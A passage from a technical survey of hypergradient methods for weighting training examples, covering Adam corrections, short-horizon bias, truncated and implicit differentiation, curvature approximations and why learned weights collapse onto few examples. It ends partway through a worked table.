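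Adam, the standard optimiser for language models, is a bigger problem because it divides each parameter's step by the typical size of that parameter's gradients. Suppose this size is 1 for one parameter and 0.01 for another, the clean gradient is (0.1, 0.02), and a training example's gradient is (0.1, −0.02). The plain alignment is 0.01 − 0.0004 = 0.0096, so the example looks helpful. Under Adam, the second parameter moves 100 times further than the first for the same gradient, so the alignment becomes 0.01 − 0.04 = −0.03 and the example is harmful.

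SAMA corrects this by multiplying each entry of v by the rate at which Adam's step changes with the gradient. Adam keeps a running average m of the gradient g and a running average s of its square. With the usual constants, ignoring small corrections, it updates them and takes a step as follows:

m' = 0.9m + 0.1g, s' = 0.999s + 0.001g², step = α m' / √s'

Differentiating the step with respect to g gives

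α (0.0999s − 0.0009mg) / s'^(3/2)

which is usually close to 0.1α/√s. The correction needs no further backward pass, because Adam already stores m and s. The formula printed in Choe and colleagues' appendix has 0.0999 in place of 0.0009, apparently because it mixes up Adam's two decay constants. For a parameter whose gradient never changes, that version gives a correction of zero, when it should be about 0.1α/|g|. Anyone writing their own version should derive the formula again.

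Choe and colleagues tested the correction on six text-classification datasets labelled by rough rules. Accuracy was 2.2 to 16.0 points higher with the correction than without it. On Yelp reviews, the method scored 93.64% with the correction and 80.96% without it, which was worse than ordinary fine-tuning at 84.32%.

These gains may not come entirely from better weights. SAMA also moves the model along v every time it updates φ. As the paper writes it, this step has a length of 1 in these experiments and trains the model directly on the clean examples, which ordinary fine-tuning did not use. The correction also changes the direction of this step. We therefore can't tell from the comparison how much of the improvement comes from weighting the noisy examples and how much from learning from the clean ones.

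### Batch normalisation and dropout

Many image networks use batch normalisation, which rescales each layer's values using their mean and variance over the current batch. This breaks the assumption that each example has its own separate loss. An image with a weight of zero still affects the mean and variance, and therefore the gradients of the other images.

The clean batch often has different class proportions from the training batch, so the virtual classifier normalises its values differently from the real one. Batch normalisation also keeps running averages of the mean and variance for use after training. Unless the code freezes these averages, the passes on the clean batch and the shifted copies change them, although those passes are not real training steps.

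Dropout, which switches off random units during training, matters most for finite differences. If the two shifted copies of the model drop different units, their losses also differ because of dropout. With a slope of 1 and a shift of 0.01 in each direction, the true difference between the losses is 0.02. If dropping different units changes the loss by 0.05, the estimate is mostly noise. Dropping the same units in both copies, or none, avoids this.

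### Small batches give noisy weights

Ren and colleagues suggest using a smaller clean batch to save time, but the noise in the clean gradient is inversely proportional to the square root of the batch size, so cutting the batch from 100 images to 25 doubles the noise. The same noisy gradient v affects every weight in the training batch.

Du and colleagues found that the ratio of the average gradient's squared length to the variance between batches was roughly ten times lower for a weighting network than for the classifier. With their hand-built input features, average accuracy rose from 70.96% with batches of 64 to 72.68% with 256 and 73.75% with 1,024. They used the same batch size for training and clean examples, so the experiment doesn't show which batch size matters more.

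Even with the shortcuts, memory becomes a problem again for large batches. Batches of 256 fit on one workstation GPU, but Du and colleagues split larger ones across several. They divide each weight by the sum of the weights in the whole batch, so the GPUs have to share that sum, and the software has to differentiate through the exchange as well.

Du and colleagues suggest gradient accumulation as a way to use less memory, but did not test it. The program processes a large batch in small pieces and adds up the gradients before updating the model. Normalised weights complicate this because each weight is divided by the sum over the whole batch, so the program would have to compute all the weights before it could normalise any of them.

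### Saving memory on the full hypergradient

Methods that keep the Hessian need even more memory. They usually store an extra vector as large as the network, which approximates H⁻¹v, and improve it at each step by multiplying it by the Hessian. *BROS* (Zhang, Kong and colleagues, 2026) reduces this memory by restricting each layer's update at each step to a small set of random directions, a quarter of the full number in most of its experiments. This makes the stored layer outputs and gradients smaller.

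Restricting the Hessian to those directions biases the estimate, so the weights can converge to the wrong values. BROS removes the bias using one additional Hessian product with random vectors of +1s and −1s.

When learning how much text to take from each of 17 sources, with a language model of 280 million parameters, BROS used about 45% less peak memory than a standard method that keeps everything at full size. It used about 27% less than a penalty method, which avoids second derivatives. On MNIST with half the labels replaced at random, BROS reached 84.30% accuracy and the full-size method reached 84.46%.

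The proven limit on the number of training steps is more than 16,000 times larger with a quarter of the directions in every layer than with all of them. Nothing in the experiments suggests a slowdown that large, so the limit is probably very loose.

BROS also shows that finite differences don't always save memory. For one block of a language model with layers of width n, Zhang, Kong and their co-authors count 72n² stored numbers for a finite-difference method that estimates the full hypergradient, and 48n² for the standard method. The finite-difference method stores more because it keeps more running copies of its variables. Both methods also store the same layer outputs. The count leaves out the records that software keeps to compute second derivatives, which were the main problem in the BERT tests, so the real gap is smaller and may be reversed. One-step unrolling has no extra vector to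 store, and finite differences or a last-layer approximation remove most of its memory overhead.

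## What goes wrong with looking one step ahead, and can the method look further?

The shortcuts in the last section all approximate the one-step hypergradient, some very closely. But even an exact one-step hypergradient measures only how the weights affect the clean-set loss after one small update. Training lasts thousands of updates, and a weight that lowers the loss now may raise it later. Researchers call this error short-horizon bias, and it is easiest to understand for step sizes.

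### Short horizons favour small steps

Wu, Ren and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization*, studied methods that tune the step size by differentiating through a few steps of training. (Mengye Ren also led the work on one-step example weights that year.) They modelled training as minimising a bowl-shaped loss, steep in some directions and flat in others, with random noise in every gradient.

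The problem appears even with two parameters. Suppose the loss has a curvature of 1 in one direction and 0.01 in the other, and noise shifts the apparent minimum at every step, with a variance of 1 in the steep direction and 100 in the flat one. The steep parameter is already close to its minimum and contributes 0.05 to the loss, while the flat parameter is still 10 units away and contributes 0.5.

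The step size that gives the lowest expected loss after one step is 0.1. A step size of 1 would nearly double the loss, from 0.55 to 0.99, because the noise would make the steep parameter jump around. But over 300 steps, a step size of 1 removes more than 99% of the flat direction's loss, and a few dozen smaller steps then reduce the loss in the steep direction. The one-step rule keeps the step size small, so in 300 steps it removes only about a seventh of the flat direction's loss.

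In a version with 1,000 directions and 250 steps, a schedule optimised for the final loss reached a loss of 4.25. The best fixed step size and momentum reached 42.19, and the one-step rule reached 63.86. Wu and colleagues showed that the one-step choice is optimal if either noise or uneven curvature is missing, but neural network training usually has both.

They found the same pattern in real networks. On MNIST, they fitted schedules for lowering the step size, each to minimise the loss after a set number of steps, from 100 to 20,000. After 20,000 steps, the training loss was more than 1,000 times as high with the schedule fitted to 100 steps as with the one fitted to 20,000. In another test, on MNIST and CIFAR-10, they adjusted the step size during training by looking five steps ahead. The step size quickly fell to very small values whatever its starting value, and training slowed badly.

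Example weights can cause the same problem, which is one reason Ren and colleagues normalise them. But normalising doesn't stop the bias from distorting the weights relative to one another.

### One step can give the wrong sign

Das and colleagues show such a distortion in a problem with one parameter θ and two sources of training data. The training loss is

L(θ, w) = w θ²/2 + (1 − w)(θ − 1)²/2

and the clean-set loss is θ²/2. The first source matches the clean set exactly, so the best w is 1.

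At θ = −10, with w = 0.5 and a step size of α = 0.1, both sources move θ upwards, the first towards 0 and the second towards 1. Their gradients are −10 and −11, and the clean gradient is −10, so the alignments are 100 and 110. The second source scores higher only because its minimum is further away, which makes its gradient larger. As a result, the one-step hypergradient lowers w when it should raise it.

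Looking T steps ahead with w held fixed gives θ_T = 0.5 − 10.5 × 0.9^T. The derivative of the clean-set loss with respect to w is then −θ_T (1 − 0.9^T), and w rises when this derivative is negative.

| Horizon T | θ after T steps | Hypergradient for w | Effect on w |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −8.95 | 0.895 | falls |
| 10 | −3.16 | 2.06 | falls |
| 28 | −0.050 | 0.047 | falls |
| 29 | 0.005 | −0.005 | rises |
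| 50 | 0.446 | −0.444 | rises |
| No limit | 0.5 | −0.5 | rises |

The hypergradient has the right sign only when the method looks at least 29 steps ahead. Looking ten steps ahead does more damage than looking one step ahead, because the hypergradient still has the wrong sign and is more than twice as large.

Das and colleagues turn this into a theorem about a run of N updates of θ (N here counts updates, not training examples). It starts at w = 0.5 and θ = −R. After every T updates of θ, the algorithm multiplies each weight by the exponential of −β times its hypergradient and normalises. With T = 1, the final w is below 0.5 if

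R > αN / ((1 − α)(1 − (1 − α)^N))

and it tends to 0 as R grows with N fixed. With a horizon of (c + 1) log(2R + 1) / log(1/(1 − α)) steps, rounded up, for some c > 0, w ends above 0.5. For large R it ends at roughly e^(β/2) / (1 + e^(β/2)) or higher. That guarantee is weak unless β is large: it is only 0.56 for β = 0.5, but 0.99 for β = 10.

The one-step method's failure is less permanent than the paper's informal version suggests when it says the weight "converges to 0". With R = 10 and α = 0.1, the condition on R holds only for runs of up to 89 updates. If β = 0.5, the one-step method pushes w down to about 0.03 by step 23. Then θ crosses zero, the sign of the hypergradient flips, and w climbs back to 0.5 at around step 115 and about 0.96 by step 580. With a horizon of 58 steps and the same β, w is updated only ten times in those 580 steps and reaches about 0.82. So the one-step method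 fails here in short runs that start far from the solution, but catches up later.

The wrong weights also do no harm to θ in this example. The second source pulls θ towards 0 faster than the first, so favouring it early speeds up training. The wrong weights do harm if training stops while w is still low, or if someone uses the learned w to train a new model from scratch.

### How far ahead is best?

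A longer horizon gives a more accurate hypergradient, but it also leaves fewer weight updates in a run of fixed length. Das and colleagues work out the best compromise for a total of N updates of θ. They assume that the loss on each source is smooth and strongly convex with bounded gradients, that the clean-set loss is smooth with bounded gradients, and that the clean-set loss of the fully trained model is a convex function of the weights. They also allow an approximate Hessian with an error of at most δ. The gap between the learned weights and the best ones, measured by clean-set loss, is then at most

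c₁ √(T/N) + (1 − αμ/2)^(T−1) (c₂αT + c₃) + c₄δ

where μ is the smallest curvature and the c's are constants. The first term grows with T because there are fewer weight updates. The second is the horizon bias, which eventually shrinks exponentially. The third comes from the Hessian approximation, and no choice of T removes it.

With exact gradients, the best T is of order log N, and the first two terms together shrink roughly like 1/√N. With stochastic gradients computed on random mini-batches, θ keeps fluctuating around its minimum. Reducing this noise takes smaller steps, and smaller steps need a longer horizon, so the best T rises to the order of √(N log N). The error then falls only like N^(−1/4), up to logarithms, so halving it takes about 16 times as many updates, compared with about four times as many with exact gradients.

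The order of growth omits some large constants. In the exact case, Das and colleagues suggest T = 2 log N / (αμ). If αμ is 0.01 and N is 10,000, T is about 1,840 steps, which allows only five weight updates. For stochastic gradients, √(N log N) minimises the bound they prove, but it may not be the true optimum because they don't rule out a better method.

The assumptions of strong convexity and bounded gradients also can't both hold everywhere, because a strongly convex loss gets steeper without limit as θ moves away from its minimum. The proof probably still works if the bounds hold only in the region that training visits, but deep networks don't satisfy the convexity assumption even there.

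Das and colleagues tested the idea on three versions of MNIST: ordinary digits, randomly rotated digits and digits with wrong labels. The validation digits were all rotated by the same angle, so the rotated source was the most useful. They trained a small image network for 1,000 or 5,000 updates at various horizons. With a very short horizon, the rotated source got too little weight and the validation loss was high. Both improved at moderate horizons and worsened again when the horizon was so long that it left few updates to the source weights.

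The experiment approximated the Hessian as 0.01 times the identity matrix. With a step size of 0.05, the method keeps a running sum of each source's gradients, multiplies it by 0.9995 at every step, and compares it with the clean gradient at the end. The gains therefore came from following the gradients along the training path, with almost no information about curvature. The method stores one vector as long as θ for every source, which is practical for three sources but impractical for a million separately weighted examples.

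### Differentiating through many steps

To compute the hypergradient exactly over T steps, the algorithm has to track how much each weight has shifted θ. Write z_i for the derivative of θ with respect to w_i. It starts at zero, and each training step changes it to

z_i ← (I − αH) z_i − α∇ℓ_i(θ)

where I is the identity matrix and H is the Hessian of the weighted training loss at the current θ. The last term is example i's new push on θ. The factor I − αH shows what happens to the earlier pushes: training soon erases them in steep directions, while in flat directions they persist. The hypergradient is ∇G(θ_T) · z_i. With T = 1, z_i is just −α∇ℓ_i(θ), which gives the one-step rule.

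Running this recursion forwards needs one vector as long as θ for each sample weight, which is about 22 terabytes for 50,000 weights and BERT-base. Working backwards from the end handles all the weights in one pass but needs θ from every step, which takes 44 gigabytes for a horizon of T = 100 steps and 4.4 terabytes for T = 10,000. *Truncated Back-propagation for Bilevel Optimization* lists a compromise called checkpointing, which stores θ only every √T steps and recomputes the rest. This cuts the 4.4 terabytes to roughly 90 gigabytes and doubles the computation.

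*Truncated Back-propagation for Bilevel Optimization* mainly studies an older shortcut, truncated backpropagation, which trains for many steps but differentiates through only the last T. It tests this shortcut on a version of Franceschi and colleagues' data hyper-cleaning test, where half of 5,000 MNIST labels are wrong. Each update of the sample weights followed 100 training steps. The F1 score in the table measures how well near-zero weights identified the wrong labels, with 1 being perfect.

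| Steps differentiated | Test accuracy (%) | Clean-set loss | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87.50 | 0.413 | 0.85 |
| 5 | 88.05 | 0.383 | 0.89 |
| 25 | 88.12 | 0.382 | 0.89 |
| 50 | 88.17 | 0.381 | 0.89 |
| 100 | 88.33 | 0.380 | 0.88 |

Five steps gave most of the benefit of 100 and ran about twice as fast. Even with one step, accuracy fell by less than a point, but this was a linear classifier, the easiest case for the method.

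The number of steps taken and the number differentiated through each affect the result. In a test on recognising handwritten characters from a single example of each, taking 50 steps and differentiating through only the last gave 97.7% accuracy. Taking one step and differentiating through it gave 96.6% after the same number of outer updates, though each update was four times faster. This fits the two-source example, where the one-step hypergradient has the right sign once θ is close to its trained value.

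If the training loss is strongly convex, the error from ignoring earlier steps shrinks at least as fast as (1 − αμ)^T, where α is the step size, μ is the curvature in the flattest direction and T is the number of steps kept. If the steepest direction curves 100 times as sharply as the flattest and α is 1 divided by the steepest curvature, this factor is 0.99^T, which halves every 69 steps. In the character test, the error decayed exponentially only when a penalty held the parameters near a fixed centre.

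The earlier guarantee that even one differentiated step can lead to an exact stationary point requires the weights to be able to push θ in every direction. That takes at least as many weights as parameters, so sample weighting rarely meets the condition. The MNIST test had 5,000 weights and 7,850 parameters, and the true hypergradient levelled off above zero. A network with millions of parameters is much further from meeting the condition, especially if a weighting network with 301 parameters sets the weights.

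### Why a longer derivative can be worse

Differentiating through more steps doesn't always bring the hypergradient closer to the right answer. Take a single training example with loss θ²/2 and weight w. Any positive weight leads to θ = 0 in the end, so the trained parameter doesn't depend on w at all, and its derivative is zero. But a larger weight gets there sooner. After T steps,

θ_T = (1 − αw)^T θ_0

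and the derivative with respect to w is −αT(1 − αw)^(T−1) θ_0. With α = 0.1 and w = θ_0 = 1, its size is 0.1 after one step, 0.39 after ten and 0.03 after fifty. So although θ moves steadily towards its minimum, the derivative gets worse for about ten steps before it improves. It gives the weight credit for speed, which has no effect on the final result.

Scieur, Gidel and colleagues (2022), in *The Curse of Unrolling*, analysed this for quadratic losses. With the step size that makes gradient descent converge fastest, the error in the derivative can grow for a number of steps proportional to the condition number, the ratio of the steepest curvature to the flattest. The peak error can be larger than the initial error by a factor of about the condition number. Smaller steps shorten or remove this phase but slow the convergence afterwards. Their experiments showed the same growth followed by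 convergence in ridge regression, a linear model with a penalty on large parameters, and in logistic regression, whose loss isn't quadratic.

Their guarantee that small enough steps prevent any initial growth assumes that the first gradient doesn't depend on the quantity being tuned. Sample weights violate this assumption because they multiply the gradients, and the example above shows initial growth even at a small step size. The curse occurs even in exact arithmetic, although Das and colleagues describe it as numerical instability.

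Mehmood, Knoll and Ochs (2026), in *Understanding the Curse of Unrolling*, extended the analysis beyond quadratics. They assume that each training step is a contraction, which means that it brings any two starting points closer together by at least a factor ρ below 1. After k steps, the derivative's error is at most

ρ^k ė₀ + k ρ^(k−1) Γ e₀

where ė₀ is the derivative's initial error, e₀ is the distance of the starting parameters from the solution, and Γ depends on how quickly the update rule's derivatives change. The second term causes the trouble, since k grows faster than ρ^(k−1) shrinks at first. It is also proportional to e₀, so starting closer to the solution makes it smaller.

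The remedy is to run the first steps without differentiating them. In the one-example problem, 50 undifferentiated steps bring θ down to 0.005, and the error in the derivative then peaks at about 0.002 instead of 0.39. So truncated backpropagation can be more accurate than differentiating through the whole run, and it needs less memory. Mehmood and colleagues also calculate how to use the computation saved. If differentiating a step takes three times as much computation as running it, then running 500 steps and differentiating them all takes the same computation as running 800 steps and differentiating only the last 400.

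Warm start, which carries θ over from one update of the weights to the next, has a similar effect because training starts near its new solution and skips most of the bad phase. The one-step methods of Ren and colleagues and Shu and colleagues already do this, though it also tends to concentrate the weights on a few examples, as the next section explains. Warm start helps much less early in training, when θ is far from any solution, which is why the two-source example failed.

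### The hypergradient at the end of training

If θ has reached the minimum of the weighted training loss, there is no need to differentiate through the steps that got it there. At the minimum θ*(w), the weighted gradients cancel:

Σ_k w_k ∇ℓ_k(θ*(w)) = 0

This holds for every choice of weights, so the left side must stay at zero when w_i changes. Its derivative with respect to w_i has two parts. One is ∇ℓ_i(θ*), the direct effect of the weight. The other is the effect of moving θ*, which is the Hessian H times ∂θ*/∂w_i. Setting their sum to zero gives

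∂θ*/∂w_i = −H⁻¹ ∇ℓ_i(θ*)

and the chain rule turns this into the true hypergradient from earlier:

∂G/∂w_i = −∇G(θ*) · H⁻¹ ∇ℓ_i(θ*)

The underlying result is the implicit function theorem, which requires a smooth loss and an invertible Hessian at the minimum. In the two-source example, H is 1 and θ* is 0.5. The two sources' gradients at θ* are 0.5 and −0.5. Raising w lowers the other weight by the same amount, so the hypergradient for w is −0.5 × (0.5 + 0.5) = −0.5, which matches the last row of the table.

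The algorithm solves H v = ∇G(θ*) for the vector v once for all examples, then computes each example's hypergradient as −v · ∇ℓ_i(θ*). This is the same dot product as in one-step unrolling, with v in place of the clean gradient, so the last section's methods for computing many alignments at once still work. For a weighting network, the hypergradient becomes −M v. Finding v is the difficult part, because the Hessian H is far too large to store.

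### Three ways to find v

No solver forms the Hessian itself. Software can multiply H by a vector for a small multiple of the time that an ordinary gradient takes, and the iterative methods rely on this. One of them uses the Neumann series, the matrix version of 1/(1 − x) = 1 + x + x² + …:

H⁻¹ = α [I + (I − αH) + (I − αH)² + …]

The series converges if every curvature is positive and α is less than 2 divided by the largest curvature. In 2020, Lorraine, Vicol and Duvenaud proposed keeping only its first terms to tune millions of hyperparameters at once. *Truncated Back-propagation for Bilevel Optimization* shows that keeping T terms gives the same answer as differentiating through the last T steps of training at the minimum.

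Keeping only one term gives H⁻¹ ≈ αI, which is one-step unrolling. The three earlier examples, with alignments of 3, −2 and 1, show the effect of further terms. With curvatures of 10 and 1 along the two parameters and α = 0.1, the series gives the scores below, where a positive score means that raising an example's weight lowers the clean-set loss.

| Terms kept | First example | Second example | Third example |
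|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | −0.20 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.39 | −0.29 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.47 | −0.37 | −0.07 |
| 10 | 0.85 | −0.75 | −0.45 |
| All | 1.20 | −1.10 | −0.80 |

The third example looks helpful with one or two terms and harmful with three or more. Its gradient helps along the steep parameter but hurts along the flat one, and each extra term gives more weight to the flat direction. The curvatures here differ only by a factor of ten. In real networks the ratio is usually much larger, and a short series can get the sign wrong for many examples.

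Conjugate gradient, a standard algorithm for solving linear equations, needs far fewer multiplications. With condition number κ, each multiplication shrinks the error bound by a factor of about 1 − 1/√κ, compared with 1 − 1/κ for the series. If κ is 100, cutting the bound to a hundredth takes about 44 multiplications instead of about 460. But conjugate gradient needs positive curvature in every direction, and the formula it is used to compute is exact only at the minimum. *Truncated Back-propagation for Bilevel Optimization* warns that when training stops short of the minimum, there is no control over the error, and the result may not even point downhill. Truncated backpropagation doesn't require training to reach the minimum.

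Liao, Dangel and Yu (2026), in *Efficient Bilevel Optimization with KFAC-Based Hypergradients*, avoid iteration altogether. They first replace the Hessian with a related matrix, the generalised Gauss–Newton matrix, which never has negative curvature. They then approximate this matrix one layer at a time with a method called Kronecker-factored approximate curvature, or KFAC. A layer's gradient is the product of its error signal e and its input h, so KFAC stores two small averages over the training data:

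A = average of h hᵀ, B = average of e eᵀ

For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the full curvature matrix has a trillion entries, while A and B have a million each. If V is the layer's clean gradient, arranged as a matrix with one row per output, the solution is B⁻¹ V A⁻¹. Computing it requires inverting two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices and doing two matrix multiplications.

In Ren and colleagues' rule, each term of the alignment is a similarity of inputs times a similarity of errors. With KFAC, it becomes

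(h_j^clean · A⁻¹ h_i) (e_j^clean · B⁻¹ e_i)

A⁻¹ shrinks the input patterns that are strong across the whole dataset. If nearly every photograph in the driving data activates the same "road" features, the plain dot product makes them all look similar, whereas the corrected one gives more weight to the features that distinguish vehicles. B⁻¹ likewise shrinks common error patterns.

Liao and colleagues used the method with networks as large as BERT. In their timing tests, it reached a lower test loss than conjugate gradient or the Neumann series and took less time per update. On BERT, it used slightly more memory than SAMA, which ignores curvature, and less than either iterative solver. They report that it consistently outperformed one-step unrolling on data hyper-cleaning and their other tasks. But its hypergradient is approximate, because KFAC ignores interactions between layers and training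 usually stops before a deep network reaches a minimum.

### Differentiating through a whole training run

The remaining option is to compute the exact derivative through every step of training. Maclaurin and colleagues did this in 2015 for runs of 100 steps. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025) introduced REPLAY, an algorithm that does this for models with billions of parameters and thousands of training steps. REPLAY combines ordinary backward differentiation with a data structure that keeps memory use manageable.

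Checkpointing at several levels makes it possible to differentiate through a long training run without storing every copy of θ. For a run of 10,000 steps, the program stores ten evenly spaced copies during the first run. When the backward pass reaches a stretch of 1,000 steps, the program reruns that stretch and stores ten copies within it, and so on down to single steps. It never holds more than about 40 copies, which take up 18 gigabytes for BERT-base, compared with 4.4 terabytes for all of them. An optimiser such as Adam would triple both figures. The program runs the training about four times, in addition to the differentiation, so one update of the sample weights takes several times the computation of training the model once.

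An exact derivative was also not enough. With standard training recipes, the final loss changes so erratically with the settings that its derivative is often a poor guide to the effect of a realistic change. The researchers therefore designed training recipes in which the result varies smoothly with the settings, and only then took gradient steps on the settings. This is a limitation for anyone who wants to keep an existing recipe.

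The method improved performance twice as much as the previous leader had in DataComp-small, a competition to choose training data for CLIP, a model that matches images with text. The data it selected for Gemma-2B, a language model with about two billion parameters, also gave better results than both existing selection methods and training on all the data. These results are the best evidence so far that looking further ahead helps on large models, but they don't isolate the effect of the horizon because the method also changed the training recipe.

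## Why do the weights collapse onto a few examples?

Warm start makes the method computationally practical because θ and the weights change together, with no retraining in between. But warm-started weights often concentrate on a few examples, even when the dataset has thousands of good ones, and the classifier then learns from very little data. Ivanova and Ablin explained how this happens when each example has its own weight. Du and colleagues later found a milder form of it in weighting networks.

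### Small advantages compound

Ivanova and Ablin's weights are positive and sum to one. Each round of their algorithm takes one gradient step of size α on θ, using the weighted training loss, and then updates every weight:

w_i ← w_i exp(β s_i) / Σ_k w_k exp(β s_k)

The score s_i is the negative hypergradient, so it is positive if raising example i's weight would lower the clean-set loss. The algorithm computes s_i with the inverse-Hessian formula, at the current θ instead of the fully trained one. This kind of multiplicative rule is a form of mirror descent.

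Suppose that the three examples used earlier keep scores of 3, −2 and 1, start with equal weights, and have β = 0.1.

| Updates | First example | Second example | Third example | Effective batch size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 3.00 |
| 5 | 0.690 | 0.057 | 0.254 | 1.84 |
| 10 | 0.876 | 0.006 | 0.118 | 1.28 |
| 50 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 1.00 |

The effective batch size is 1 divided by the sum of the squared weights, as in the random-weight test earlier.

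The third example is helpful, but after 50 updates its weight is only about 0.00005. The weights must sum to one, so an example with a positive score can lose weight when other examples score higher. Each update multiplies the weights, so these decreases compound.

In Ivanova and Ablin's two-cluster regression problem, the exact method spread the weight almost evenly over the useful cluster. The warm-started algorithm left only a few points with any weight, and its model was less accurate.

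### Fast θ or fast weights

The outcome depends on whether θ or the weights move faster. If θ moves much faster, it stays close to the parameters that full training with the current weights would give, so the scores are nearly the true hypergradients. Ivanova and Ablin prove that the weights follow the exact method's path more closely as β shrinks towards zero. However, halving β doubles the number of updates the weights need.

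If the weights move much faster than θ, they settle before θ has changed noticeably, so we can find where they settle by holding θ fixed. If every example's loss has the same Hessian, the scores stay constant, as in the table, and the example with the highest score ends up with all the weight.

If the Hessians differ, the scores change with the weights, and several examples can keep some weight. Ivanova and Ablin show that their number is generally at most p, the number of parameters in θ:

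1. A weight stops changing only when it is zero or when its score equals the weighted average score. All the examples that keep some weight must therefore have the same score.
2. Each score is a dot product ∇ℓ_i · g. The vector g is the clean gradient multiplied by the inverse Hessian, and all the examples share it.
3. If l examples keep some weight, g has to satisfy l equations, but it has only p entries to adjust. If l is greater than p, the equations almost never have a solution.

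The earlier training gradients were (−2, −1), (1, 1) and (−2, 1). With g = (−0.5, 0), the first and third examples score 1, but the second scores −0.5. Only g = 0 gives all three the same score.

Ivanova and Ablin also simulated five examples with three parameters. The limit allows three non-zero weights, but most random starting points led to one.

The exception g = 0 helps explain why the exact method works. In the two-cluster problem, the trained model approaches the useful cluster's true relation as weight moves to that cluster. The clean gradient then shrinks almost to zero, and the scores shrink with it, so the weights stop moving while they are still spread over many points. When θ lags behind, the clean gradient stays large and the weights keep concentrating.

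### What the theory assumes

The two theorems assume strong convexity, which deep networks lack. Their other main limitation is that they cover only the extremes, where one set of variables moves far faster than the other. Real runs fall in between, although Ivanova and Ablin report that warm-started methods drift towards sparse weights in practice.

The theorem for fast weights also assumes that the weights converge when θ is fixed. Ivanova and Ablin could not prove this, and some of their simulated runs oscillated without seeming to converge.

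The limit of p non-zero weights is severe for a model with two parameters and 500 training points, but it doesn't restrict a model with more parameters than training examples, as most neural networks have. The compounding in the table doesn't depend on the number of parameters, however, so the weights may still collapse when the model is large.

The weights also collapse without the multiplicative rule. Ivanova and Ablin tested this on the two-cluster problem by passing a free number for each example through a sigmoid, dividing the results by their sum, and updating the free numbers by ordinary gradient steps. Between roughly iterations 1,000 and 5,000, the weights were well spread over the right cluster, and training a model to completion with them would have given a good result. But θ had not yet adapted to those weights, and by the time it did, they had become sparse. This suggests saving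 the weights partway through and training a new model with them, if one can tell when to stop.

### A thousandfold window on MNIST

Ivanova and Ablin then tried a harder version of data hyper-cleaning. They took 8,000 MNIST digits and gave each one a 90% chance of getting a random wrong label, so only about 800 labels were correct. With ten digits, every label is equally likely for any image, so the labels as a whole carry no information. A classifier can learn only if the weights pick out the correctly labelled images.

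They trained a linear classifier with SOBA, an algorithm that Dagréou, Vaiter and colleagues (2022) introduced in *A framework for bilevel optimization that enables stochastic and global variance reduction*. At each step, SOBA uses a few random examples to update θ, the sample weights, and an estimate of the vector v from the inverse-Hessian formula, all at the same time. Each run lasted 12,000 steps, and the outcome depended on the ratio of the outer step size to the inner one, β/α.

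| Ratio β/α | Final weights | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Well below 0.1 | Still almost equal | About 10%, the same as guessing |
| 0.1 to 100 | Spread over the correctly labelled images | Close to training on the 800 correct images alone |
| Well above 100 | On very few images, eventually on one | Falls |

Training speed differs greatly between the two ends of the middle range. With α capped at 0.01 and β at 1, β was 0.001 at a ratio of 0.1 and 1 at a ratio of 100, so training at the low end was about 1,000 times slower. The fast settings are next to those where the weights collapse. In a separate test with α fixed at 0.001, only a very narrow range of β gave good results quickly.

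Even when one image held all the weight, the classifier was much more accurate than one trained on that image alone, because it had learned from the other images before they lost their weight.

Some of the fall in accuracy at high ratios may instead come from θ learning more slowly, because once β has reached its cap, the ratio can rise only if α falls. At a ratio of 10,000, α is 0.0001.

A linear classifier for MNIST has about 7,850 parameters, so the theoretical limit would allow nearly all 8,000 images to keep some weight and can't explain this collapse. The case with equal Hessians, in which one example gets all the weight, describes the result better.

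Anyone repeating the test should also check the paper's reference value for ideal weights. Ivanova and Ablin measured concentration by entropy, −Σ w_i log w_i, which is zero when one example has all the weight and log n when n examples share it equally. Equal weights on the 800 correct images have an entropy of log 800, or about 6.7. The paper gives 0.1 × log 8,000, or about 0.9, which would be the entropy of equal weights on only two or three images.

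### Why the convergence theorems still hold

Other researchers had already proved that warm-started bilevel methods converge. In *Amortized Implicit Differentiation for Stochastic Bilevel Optimization*, Arbel and Mairal (2021) showed that if the inner problem is strongly convex, a warm-started method can match the convergence rate of one with unbiased estimates of the true hypergradient. Dagréou and colleagues proved a similar result for SOBA, but neither theorem rules out a collapse.

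Part of the reason is that both theorems limit how fast the weights can move. Arbel and Mairal take several steps on θ for every update of the weights, a number of the order of the condition number. For a condition number of 100, that means hundreds of steps, or thereabouts. SOBA takes one step on each, but the theorem requires β to be a particular multiple of α that depends on constants nobody can easily compute for a real problem. (Ivanova and Ablin's own discussion of this condition has the ratio the wrong way up.)

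The theorems show only that the average squared hypergradient becomes small, so the method approaches a stationary point. That point may not be the best one, and sparse weightings can be stationary too. With sigmoid weights, an example that has lost nearly all its weight has a tiny hypergradient even if it would be useful, because the sigmoid is almost flat where its output is near zero.

Recovery is slow for the same reason. In the table of multiplicative updates, if the scores of the first and third examples were swapped, their weights would take 50 updates to become equal again.

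Warm start doesn't always end this way. Dagréou and colleagues ran SOBA on 20,000 MNIST images with random labels on half of them, and its test error fell quickly and ended lower than that of two earlier methods. The other half kept their original labels, which makes the task much easier. The weights also didn't have to sum to one, so raising one didn't automatically lower the others, which may also have helped.

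### The one-step method has the same competition

Du and colleagues study one-step unrolling with weights that a network produces and the virtual update normalises. Write S for the sum of the weights in the batch and p_i = w_i/S for example i's share. The virtual update is

θ̂ = θ − (α/S) Σ_k w_k ∇ℓ_k(θ)

Raising w_i gives example i's gradient more influence, but it also raises S, which reduces every other example's share. Differentiating both effects gives

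∂θ̂/∂w_i = −(α/S) (∇ℓ_i − Σ_k p_k ∇ℓ_k)

The dot product with the clean gradient at θ̂ turns the gradients into alignments. A gradient step on separate weights is then

w_i ← w_i + (αβ/S) (a_i − ā), where ā = Σ_k p_k a_k

As described earlier, whether an example gains weight depends on how its alignment compares with the average. That average rises over time as well-aligned examples gain weight, so other examples fall below it.

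The three examples with alignments of 3, −2 and 1 show this clearly. Start with weights of 1 and hold the alignments fixed. For small steps, the weights pass through these stages:

| Stage | First example | Second example | Third example | Average alignment ā | Effective batch size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.67 | 3 |
| Third weight at its highest | 1.17 | 0.78 | 1.01 | 1.00 | 2.92 |
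| Second weight reaches zero | 1.49 | 0 | 0.89 | 2.25 | 1.88 |
| End | 1.73 | 0 | 0 | 3.00 | 1 |

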